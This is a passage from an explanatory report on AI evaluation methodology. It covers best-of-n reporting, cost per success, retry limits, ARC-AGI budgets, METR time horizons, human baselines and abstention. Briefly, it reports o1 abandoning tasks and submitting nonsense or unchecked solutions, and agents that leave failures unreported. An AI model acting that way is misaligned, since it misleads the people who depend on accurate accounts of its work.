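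Publishing the best of several complete runs would be best-of-*n* selection using the answer key. Given the spread Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of a whole coding benchmark, the best run would typically score one to three points above the average, which is enough to decide many close comparisons between models. But Forlini gives no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, and some of the changes raised Anthropic's scores.

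Companies now usually state which effort setting they used, meaning how much reasoning the model does before it answers. OpenAI describes the scores in its post as "the maximum at any effort". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports every model at the highest available effort except where a cell is marked otherwise. These labels are useful, but some rows still aren't comparable. On one coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 ran at "Xhigh" effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at "Medium". According to a footnote, each company's scores on a cybersecurity test come from different tasks, so readers can't use that row to rank the models.

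Some companies report the most favourable scores they can find for their rivals. Meta does this on many benchmarks in its comparisons for Muse Spark, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* found a similar rule under xAI's table for Grok 4.6, in which competitors held seven of the ten best scores. This avoids understating rivals' scores, but it can still mix results from different harnesses and numbers of attempts.

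### A real score can still make an unfair comparison

There is a good case for counting selection as part of the system. A customer who asks a question and receives one answer has little reason to care whether the system wrote one draft or 64. Reasoning models already try several approaches one after another within a single response, as xAI says Grok 3 does. It would be arbitrary for testers to accept this but reject trying several approaches in parallel.

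This argument covers only systems that people can use. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported in April 2025 that o3 had scored lower on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath than OpenAI originally stated. The ARC Prize Foundation said that every released version of o3 used less computing power than the one it had tested. The problem came up again with Astra. OpenAI briefly raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said that the higher figure reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

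The argument also supports only a claim about the system itself. Grok 3 with 64 votes did score 93.3%, but that doesn't show that Grok 3 is better at mathematics than o3-mini-high. To show that, xAI would have needed to give both models the same number of samples and the same selector.

Even then, the cost may differ, because one attempt can involve very different amounts of work. Artificial Analysis, for example, scores Astra at 43 on its index of benchmarks at low effort and 57 at maximum effort. Brown and colleagues also found that five attempts by a cheap model solved more software issues for less money than one attempt by a stronger model, an advantage that a rule of equal attempts would hide.

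Researchers who want to know which model is better should compare them with the same number of samples, the same selector and the same budget. Buyers may learn more from each product's score in its best available configuration, listed with its cost. Comparing a 64-sample vote with a rival's single attempt, without giving costs, helps neither group.

### What a score has to disclose

For other people to compare a score that involves repeated attempts, it needs to come with:

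- the number of attempts per task, and how many of them the system submitted for grading;
- the selector, and whether it had access to the answer key or hidden tests;
- the single-attempt score under otherwise identical conditions;
- the model version, effort setting, tools and harness, and whether customers can use the same configuration;
- the total cost per task, including discarded attempts;
- the number of complete runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them;
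- the same information for every rival in the comparison.

Anthropic's report of an 80.2% score for Sonnet 4 meets much of this standard. Anthropic describes the selector, states that it did not use hidden tests and gives the single-attempt score, but omits the number of attempts and their cost. The Gemini Team did better by reporting the number of attempts and comparable figures for GPT-4.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are normal, because the model version, the time limit and the grading often change until launch. He wants companies that revise a published score to report what changed in the test. Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items in Astra's hallucination benchmark. Without that number, readers can't judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is more than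 chance variation.

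## Cost limits and retry allowances

An AI system's success rate depends partly on how much its users will spend on each task, because more tokens, time or attempts usually raise it. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents, METR quotes an extreme case in which the programming system AlphaCode solved close to 0% of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The note also mentions a test in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, limited models to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate time horizons.

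### What one success costs

Suppose that each attempt costs *c*, that checking its result costs *v*, and that attempts succeed independently with probability *p*. A user who keeps trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

cost per success = (*c* + *v*) ÷ *p*

A contractor might charge $100 for a small software repair, while an agent's attempt might cost $2, plus $5 of a programmer's time to check it. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, a working repair costs $7 ÷ 0.3, or about $23. At 5% it costs $140, and hiring the contractor is cheaper. The two cost the same at a success rate of 7%, so an agent can be worth using even when it succeeds so rarely that hardly anyone would say it can do the job.

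Erol and colleagues use a simpler version, the "cost-of-pass", which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. This leaves out the $5 check, so the agent with a 5% success rate would seem to cost $40 per repair. That figure is right only if checking is free, for example because a test suite already exists.

The formula applies to one task at a time. If the agent succeeds 55% of the time on half of the repairs and 5% on the other half, its average success rate is 30%, but the average repair costs $76, not the $23 the formula gives for a 30% rate. Costs also vary by chance. At a 5% success rate, one repair in twenty takes more than 58 attempts and costs over $400.

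### When to stop retrying

Most users would give up long before the 58th attempt. If they allow at most *k* attempts and then pay a person *H* to do the task, the expected cost is

*S* × (*c* + *v*) ÷ *p* + (1 − *S*) × *H*

where *S* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that the agent succeeds within the allowance. With three attempts, the average repair costs $50 at a 30% success rate and $106 at 5%. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, includes a similar calculation with a single attempt, called "try 1 time, then fix it".

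The result lies between the cost per success and the cost of the person, so a cap can't change which of the two is cheaper. A cap helps when nobody knows the success rate beforehand. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of the repairs and never on the others, and users can't tell them apart. With unlimited retries, they would keep paying for the impossible repairs forever. A cap of three attempts gives the lowest average cost, $69 per repair. After two failures, the next attempt still has an 8% chance of success, just above the break-even rate of 7%, but after three the chance is below 4%.

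### When a failure does damage

So far, the programmer has caught every failure, so each failure has cost only the attempt and the check. Suppose instead that the check misses 5% of bad repairs and each missed one does $1,000 of damage. At a 30% success rate, about a tenth of the repairs that pass the check are bad, and the average cost rises from $23 to $125. A slower check that costs $20 and misses only 1% of bad repairs would lower the average to $94. Paying four times as much for checking would be worthwhile, but the saving over a contractor who makes no such mistakes would be small.

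Some failures do their damage before anyone can check them. A repair might go straight into a running shop, or a refund might go to the wrong customer. On average, (1 − *p*)/*p* failures come before the first success, which is 2.3 at a success rate of 30% and 19 at 5%. If each does damage *L*, the cost per success becomes

(*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *L*) ÷ *p*

At 30%, $33 of damage per failure makes the agent as expensive as the contractor. The table shows the average cost of a repair under each arrangement.

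| Arrangement | 30% success rate | 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor does everything | $100 | $100 |
| Retry until a repair works | $23 | $140 |
| One attempt, then the contractor | $77 | $102 |
| Up to three attempts, then the contractor | $50 | $106 |
| Retry until the check accepts a repair; it misses 5% of bad ones, at $1,000 each | $125 | $559 |
| Retry until a repair works; every failure does $50 of damage | $140 | $1,090 |

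A failure may also make a retry impossible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, it can't try again, whatever the budget, so only the single-attempt success rate counts. Benchmarks usually restore the starting state before each attempt, so their retry scores don't apply to such work unless the agent can practise on a copy.

### o3 within and above the limit

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of spending. The test consisted of 100 unpublished puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

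| | Within the $10,000 limit | With about 172 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Cost of the whole run | $2,680 | $456,000 |

Only the lower score qualified for the public leaderboard. Each percentage point beyond it cost about $38,000. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so even the cheaper setting cost about five times as much as a person. The larger run showed that o3 could solve more of the puzzles at higher cost. After these tests, ARC Prize required every reported result to include its cost.

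The dollar figures are estimates. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when the results came out, and Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cost of the larger run was undisclosed. ARC Prize later estimated the cost using o1-pro's prices and then o3-pro's, at $80 per million tokens. The runs' token counts, 33.5 million and 5.7 billion, do not depend on the price, so reporting them along with the dollar figures lets readers recalculate the cost.

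### Cost limits in later ARC contests

ARC Prize also holds contests for outside developers, with much tighter limits. One allowed $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per puzzle.

The 2026 contest limited hardware and running time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran for twelve hours on four L4 graphics chips, without internet access. To fit a 176-billion-parameter model onto the chips, the entry removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three-bit precision. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

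ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* also includes a small retry allowance. It calls for two answers to every test grid and gives full credit if either is correct. The score is therefore pass@2, and a system whose guesses were independent and right half the time would score 75%.

ARC Prize announced the final results of its contest on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the contest's 85% threshold on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Two years earlier, ARC Prize had expected that o3 might score below 30% on that benchmark even with high compute.

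The winning contest entry on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 100% with the harness that preserves its reasoning and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

These newer tests now exceed ARC Prize's cost limit for commercial models. Its testing policy still allows at most $10,000 per run and uses a single run for each score, but all twelve results it published for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

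More reasoning did not always make those runs more expensive. With the standard harness, Astra's run at an effort of "none" scored 35.2% and cost almost twice as much as its maximum-effort run, which scored 62.7%. The maximum-effort run was probably cheaper because better planning avoided wasted moves. The effort setting alone therefore doesn't show how much a score cost.

### Performance as a function of spending

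METR's July note starts from two curves, which show the scores an agent and a person reach at each level of spending. A benchmark normally reports one point on the agent's curve, the agent's score at a fixed budget. This is enough if the curve soon levels off. If it keeps rising, testers can report how much each further dollar adds to the score, or how much the agent must spend to reach a given score.

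They can also subtract the cost from the value of the score, which requires deciding what a better score is worth. The note warns that equal gains in success rate may not be equally valuable. Going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

Comparing the agent's curve with a person's gives several more measures. For example, a person might improve a program's score by one point for every $20 spent, while an agent improves it quickly at first and then slows down.

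| Spent on the agent | Agent's score | Cost of the same score from a person | Saving | Person's cost ÷ agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30 | $600 | $500 | 6 |
| $400 | 40 | $800 | $400 | 2 |
| $900 | 45 | $900 | $0 | 1 |
| $2,000 | 50 | $1,000 | −$1,000 | 0.5 |

The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. In this example it is $900. The greatest saving, $500, comes after only $100 of spending. A sensible buyer would stop paying the agent at about that point and hire a person for further improvements. The ratio in the last column depends on the score the buyer wants, so the agent costs a sixth as much as a person for 30 points but not for 45.

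METR's time horizons also compare agents with people, but they don't fully specify how much an agent may spend. This matters little if the agent stops improving long before its cost approaches what a person would be paid for the same work. Kwa and colleagues gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off.

METR (2026) tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates, it estimated that a 1% speed-up by humans costs about $2,500. Six models then tried to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

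The highest figure, for Claude Opus 4.8, depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. It falls to $120 if people can achieve a 1% speed-up for $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. It is also based on the model's full speed-up, though only about 60% of that came from changes that the contest's maintainer would accept.

### How a fixed budget ages

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

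At that rate, a $10,000 limit would after two years allow a run that would have cost $1.7 million at the start. The larger o3 run, which cost $456,000, would fit under the limit after about 18 months. To keep the limit equally strict, an organiser would have to lower it to about $770 after one year and $60 after two.

The 13-fold figure is an average, and individual rates differ so much that no single correction will keep every budget up to date. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest just after models first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites falls in the cost-of-pass of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

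These rates also apply to scores that some model has already reached. The best available performance can still get more expensive, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 bills show.

A cheaper model doesn't lower the other costs of the work. If the $2 repair attempt falls to 15 cents after a year while the check still costs $5, each success at a 5% rate costs $103 instead of $140. Even if attempts were free, each success would cost $100, the same as the contractor. The agent would need a higher success rate or a cheaper check to be clearly worthwhile. In the NanoGPT runs, experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of most bills, so lower token prices alone would have saved little.

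### A fixed sum or the cost of a person

A fixed sum per task is the easier rule to apply because entrants know it in advance, organisers can enforce it, and nobody has to estimate wages or working times. It also protects organisers from bills like the one for the larger o3 run. But one sum rarely suits tasks of different sizes. Ten dollars is generous for a two-minute lookup and far too little for a two-week project. The limit also becomes looser every year as models get cheaper.

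The cost of paying a person to do a task grows with the size of the task. It also changes slowly over time, so a claim that an agent can do a job for less than a person means much the same from one year to the next. This is usually the comparison that matters to an employer.

The human cost is hard to establish, as the NanoGPT estimates show. Testers also have to decide what to include in it. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempted ARC-AGI-3 game before bonuses, but calculated that their brains used less than a tenth of a cent of electricity. For a problem that nobody has solved, there may be no human cost to use.

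Using a person's cost as a spending limit can also be too lenient. The $100 repair allows 14 attempts at $7 each, enough for an agent that succeeds in 5% of single attempts to complete 51% of the repairs and pass a 50% cut-off. But once the contractor has done the remaining 49%, the average repair has cost about $120. A fair comparison sets the $100 against the total cost, including checks, failed attempts, damage and the work people have to finish.

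A spending limit based on what a human would cost is better for testing whether an AI system can take over paid work, provided testers count all the costs. A fixed limit is better for ranking models because it doesn't depend on an uncertain wage estimate, but the organisers should date it and revise it regularly. Testers who record scores at several levels of spending don't have to choose between the two in advance, since readers can apply either limit to the same results.

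## Human success rates as the reference point

Competent people sometimes fail at tasks, and we still consider them able to do their jobs. This suggests counting an AI system as able to do a task if it succeeds at least as often as a competent person would. The cut-off would then depend on the task instead of being an arbitrary number, and would be higher for copying figures than for finding obscure bugs. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that people also succeed less often as tasks get longer and harder, so neither people nor AI may ever reach 50% success at every task length.

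This standard requires someone to decide who counts as competent and to measure how often those people succeed under the same conditions as the system. It also requires that two workers with the same success rate be equally good at the task. Published comparisons between AI and people often fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

### A percentile is not a success rate

A level such as "50th percentile of skilled adults" specifies only a rank among people, so the success rate it requires depends on the task. Suppose 100 accountants take two tests. In the first, they trace errors in badly kept books, and their success rates range from 30% to 90%, with a median of 60%. In the second, they copy invoices into a ledger, and their success rates range from 98% to 99.8%, with a median of 99%. A system at the 50th percentile fails 40% of the time on the first test and 1% of the time on the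 second. A system that succeeds 95% of the time on both tests would rank above every accountant on the first and below every accountant on the second.

Ranks are also harder to measure when people perform almost equally well. If a system gets 99% of 1,000 invoices right, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. That interval covers two thirds of the accountants' range, so luck alone could move the system past dozens of them.

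Burnell and colleagues rank AI systems by the share of a human sample they outperform. For the top of the scale, they considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample on every faculty, which would be stricter than the 99th percentile, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If testers publish the human scores along with the system's rank, readers can see what success rate the rank implies.

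### One person or a whole panel

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that 100% of its puzzles were solvable. A puzzle counted as solvable if some participants solved it, even if others failed. This is pass@*k* with *k* people in place of *k* attempts. If ten people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, the group solves more than 99.9% of the puzzles, while the average member solves 60%.

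For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game, without instructions and for at most 30 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of them completed all its levels, and the foundation sent games with fewer solvers back to their designers. A game that each person has only a 20% chance of completing would still qualify 62% of the time. Many of the games had six or more solvers, so people generally did better than that, but six in ten is still far from 100%. Because the foundation only included games that people had solved, the fact that people can solve 100% of them doesn't show how well a typical person plays.

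A panel result is good evidence that a task is sound, because a puzzle that two strangers solved is unlikely to have a wrong answer key. But it is a stricter standard for AI than it looks, because a system that must solve everything anyone on the panel solved has to do better than most, and perhaps all, of the panel's members.

Using specialists changes the human reference point in a different way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of programmers on a few real issues in METR's own code. The code's maintainers fixed one issue in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81. Over four such comparisons, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Maintainers judged that two of the contractors' four solutions were ready to use, one had minor flaws, and one needed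 changes before use. The contractors' success rate was therefore 50% or 75%, depending on whether minor flaws counted as failure. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that programmers who all count as competent can get very different results.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a player wins. An action is a move that affects the game, and a model's internal reasoning doesn't count. The score for a level is

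(human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

with a small, capped bonus for agents that need fewer actions than the human. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops an agent after five times the human count. Later levels carry more weight than the introductory ones, and an unfinished level earns nothing.

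The "human" in this formula is the upper-median player. The foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and, if there were four or five of them, takes the third-best. The ranking excludes people who failed the level, which raises the standard. If only four of ten people complete a level, the third-best of the four did better than seven of the ten. A typical member of the public would therefore probably score below 100%.

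A score of this kind is not a success rate either. The best model at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 81.2% with the standard harness. A model could score 81.2% by completing every level with 11% more actions than the reference player, or by matching the reference player on most levels and failing the rest.

### How often METR's experts succeeded

Kwa and colleagues published success rates for the people who attempted METR's tasks. On very short tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. On longer software and research tasks, skilled contracted professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. Elsewhere in their paper, Kwa and colleagues give the number of attempts at these longer tasks as 454, which would make the rate 63%.

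METR's decisions about the tests affected both rates. It dropped short tasks that more than one person had failed, which raised the 95% figure. On the longer tasks, it paid contractors bonuses for success and speed, so someone who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task. Some contractors also lacked the necessary expertise. For seven research tasks with an eight-hour limit, METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for about that long, so roughly half of them would fail however good they were. These people could also use AI tools, which may have raised the average that models had to match.

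METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task, but when it fitted its usual curve to their results, their 50% time horizon was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues considered this figure artificially low. They noted that the best models would pass it in less than seven months if the existing trend continued. xAI's Grok 4 passed it in July 2025, with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes.

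By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The models' 50% horizons of up to 27 hours are many times the contractors' 50% horizon of an hour and a half. That ratio exaggerates the models' lead, because the contractors' figure comes from an older set of tasks and includes attempts by people who gave up early.

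### Timing only the successful attempts

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, leaving out failed attempts. Suppose five people try a task. Two succeed, after three and four hours, and the other three give up after eight hours each. The task counts as about three and a half hours long, but the five people worked 31 hours in total, so an employer would have paid for fifteen and a half hours of work per success.

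Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for counting only successful human attempts when measuring task length. METR could not collect enough attempts to measure how success depends on time for every task, and many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions. They acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what models can do. The effect is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

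A 50% horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model is as reliable as a professional given eight hours, because nobody has shown how often the professional would succeed. The horizon is based on how long successful people took and does not account for how many others failed. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that counting the failures raises the horizons. ErnestScribbler also points out that if METR's strongest people timed its hardest tasks, those tasks will look shorter than they would be for the people who timed the easy ones. This could change the estimated doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test it without more data from METR.

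### The longest task at which a model beats people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human failures instead of discarding them. Its alternative horizon is the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. Both success curves have the logistic shape of METR's standard ones. If *h* and *β* are the 50% horizon and steepness of the model's curve, and *H* and *B* those of the human curve, the two curves cross at

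(*h*^*β* ÷ *H*^*B*)^(1/(*β* − *B*))

The contractors had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a steepness of about 0.56. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes and a steepness of about 0.83, so its curve started higher and fell faster as tasks got longer. The curves cross at about four and a half hours, and the contractors did better on tasks longer than that.

The human-reliability horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. If both trends continued, models would reach a one-month horizon in December 2026 by the human standard and in November 2030 by the fixed 50% standard. The human-reliability horizon grows faster because the human standard gets easier to meet as tasks get longer. By the fitted curve, the contractors would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks.

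METR has long played down its human success rates because the contractors had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The post tests how much this matters by assuming that better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 22% on the contractors' curve. The table shows success rates calculated from the post's figures.

| Length of task | METR's contractors | Assumed stronger people | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
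|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 74% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours 30 minutes | 36% | 62% | 36% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 16% | 33% |

Measured against the real contractors, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Measured against hypothetical stronger people, its horizon was 35.9 minutes, slightly shorter than the 39.4 minutes for OpenAI's older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A change in the human baseline that nobody could rule out reversed the order of the two models and shortened Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of about 12 billion.

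A commenter doubted that Claude was already an exceptional programmer and suspected that the enormous figure came from poor results on easier tasks. The post's author replied that the figure showed only that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's existing contractors, not that it was better than properly motivated engineers. The author still preferred an imperfect human comparison to a fixed success rate with no known connection to human performance. With the stronger baseline, the projected date when AI would beat people on tasks of every length moved only from September to December 2026.

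The author is right that a fixed success rate doesn't measure human-level performance, but the dates are not very reliable. They come from fitting a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, and the author found that the evidence for this shape depended heavily on which models were included. The horizons also depend on small differences in steepness. Opus 4.5 had a steepness of about 0.58, close to the contractors' 0.56. At 0.65, with the same 50% horizon, its curve would have crossed theirs at about 3,000 hours instead of 7.4 billion.

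The commenter's suspicion points to a flaw in the measure. A model can gain years of horizon by doing worse on short tasks, because those failures flatten its fitted curve and a flatter curve stays above the human one for longer. The post also used curves that were slightly too flat, which METR (2026) corrected in March.

Even with perfect data, beating people would not always show that a system can do a task. On tasks of four and a half hours, GPT-5 and the contractors failed equally often, almost two thirds of the time. A model that succeeds at 23% of 16-hour tasks beats the contractors, but most employers would say neither can do the work. A claim of ability therefore needs a minimum success rate as well as a comparison with people.

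### The same success rate with different mistakes

A person and an agent can have the same success rate but differ in how many of their failures they report. Suppose each handles 900 of 1,000 refunds correctly. If the person notices and reports 80 of the 100 failures and the agent only 20, customers are left to discover 20 of the person's wrong refunds and 80 of the agent's. METR's contractors often failed by giving up, which is visible to whoever assigned the work. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that in half of them it had abandoned the task early and submitted either nonsense or a solution it hadn't checked. Newer models may check their work more carefully, but a success rate alone wouldn't show this.

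Automatic tests can also miss differences in quality between attempts that pass. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. An agent that matches a person's pass rate on these tests may still produce work that needs more repair than the person's.

People and AI systems also differ in how much a second attempt helps. GPT-5's results varied between attempts on only about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours. If it succeeds half the time on that third, a second attempt raises the share of all these tasks it solves from 50% to only 58%. Two people who each succeed half the time would solve 75% between them if their failures were unrelated. The real figure would be lower, because many people fail the same hard tasks, but colleagues have different training and experience, while a second run of GPT-5 uses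 the same model.

Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between their results. This is partly because long tasks are harder for all of them, but the correlation was still 0.40 after adjusting for task length.

Shared mistakes matter most when many copies of a model do the same job. Suppose a shop changes its returns policy, and each of its ten clerks has a 10% chance of misreading the new rule. On average, one clerk gets it wrong, and the others may notice that their refunds differ. If the shop instead uses ten copies of a model that all read the rule the same way, there is a 10% chance that every refund is wrong, with no differences between the copies' refunds to reveal the mistake. The average error rate is the same in both cases. But once somebody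 notices the mistake, the shop can correct all ten copies by changing one instruction.

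## Declining uncertain tasks instead of succeeding at nearly all

A clerk who can settle only four out of five refund disputes may still be dependable if they pass the fifth to a colleague, and the same might hold for an AI agent. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a company can deploy an agent with an 80% success rate also depends on whether it can pick out the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and on how much the extra review costs. An agent that fails at a fifth of all tasks could then meet a 99% standard on the work it keeps.

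Judging such an agent takes two numbers:

coverage = tasks attempted ÷ all tasks

error rate on attempted tasks = failed attempts ÷ tasks attempted

The success rate of the agent and its human colleagues together also depends on how well people handle the rest:

coverage × agent's success rate on attempted tasks + (1 − coverage) × people's success rate on the others

### When handing over is the better choice

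C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a system that classifies things should refuse to answer. In the version given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs *r*. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average. The system should therefore answer only if 1 − *p* is less than *r*, which means

*p* > 1 − *r*

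If passing a refund to a colleague costs a fifth as much as getting it wrong, an AI agent should handle only the refunds it has more than an 80% chance of getting right. It doesn't need to know the exact chance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

Chow also found that refusing tasks brings diminishing returns. An agent that hands over its least certain tasks first avoids many failures at the start. Once it is handing over tasks with a 95% chance of success, it gives up 20 of them for each failure it avoids.

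Most benchmarks give no reason to refuse at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

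*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is zero when *p* equals *t* and positive when *p* is higher, so answering is better than refusing only above the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A refusal scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1/(1 − *t*) points less, so the scheme is Chow's rule with *r* = 1 − *t*.

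A stated penalty works only if models respond to it. GPT-4o refuses more often when it is less confident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that it was equally likely to answer or refuse at about 77% confidence. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models didn't refuse often enough when penalties were high. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty and was still useful for ranking their answers, so they would have scored higher if they had used it to decide when to refuse. Training with one fixed penalty teaches a model only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how to train a model to follow whichever threshold the user sets.

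### What 99% on the attempted tasks requires

Suppose an agent would succeed at 800 of 1,000 tasks if it attempted them all. Instead, it hands over 300 and succeeds at 693 of the other 700, which is 99%.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Handed over | 107 | 193 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Suppose an agent would succeed at 800 of 1,000 tasks and hands 300 of the 1,000 to people. To succeed at 99% of the 700 it keeps, it must hand over 193 of the 200 tasks it would fail and only 107 of those it would get right. If it chose the 300 at random, its success rate on the rest would still be 80%. Even with the better selection, if people succeeded at 90% of the 300, the combined success rate would be 96.3%.

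The agent needs good discrimination, meaning it gives higher confidence to tasks it will get right than to those it will get wrong. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The agent in the example needs an AUROC of about 0.92 if it only sorts tasks into "keep" and "hand over". It needs about 0.98 if its confidence varies smoothly, following separate bell curves of equal width for successes and failures.

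With an AUROC of 0.7 and the same bell curves, the 300 tasks handed over would include only about 104 of the failures, and the agent would get 86% of the remaining tasks right. To reach 99%, it would have to hand over nearly every task.

Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate, can't make up for poor discrimination between successes and failures. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which tasks to hand over. An agent that reports 40% on every success and 30% on every failure is badly calibrated, yet a cut-off at 35% would separate the two groups perfectly. Testers can find that cut-off from past results. They can also correct poor calibration by rescaling the confidence figures, but rescaling doesn't change the order of the tasks.

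### How well agents predict their own failures

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to each estimate whether software fixes by the same model would work on 100 tasks. The models were far too optimistic. After seeing the finished fixes, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate, but the actual rate was 22%. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates reduced their average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1, but their AUROC was only 0.58. Across the three models and three ways of asking, before or after the work, AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

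Chatrath and colleagues found somewhat better discrimination in a clinical audit. Sixteen agents read patient records and answered questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. Even on the half of cases where it was most confident, no agent got more than 83.7% right.

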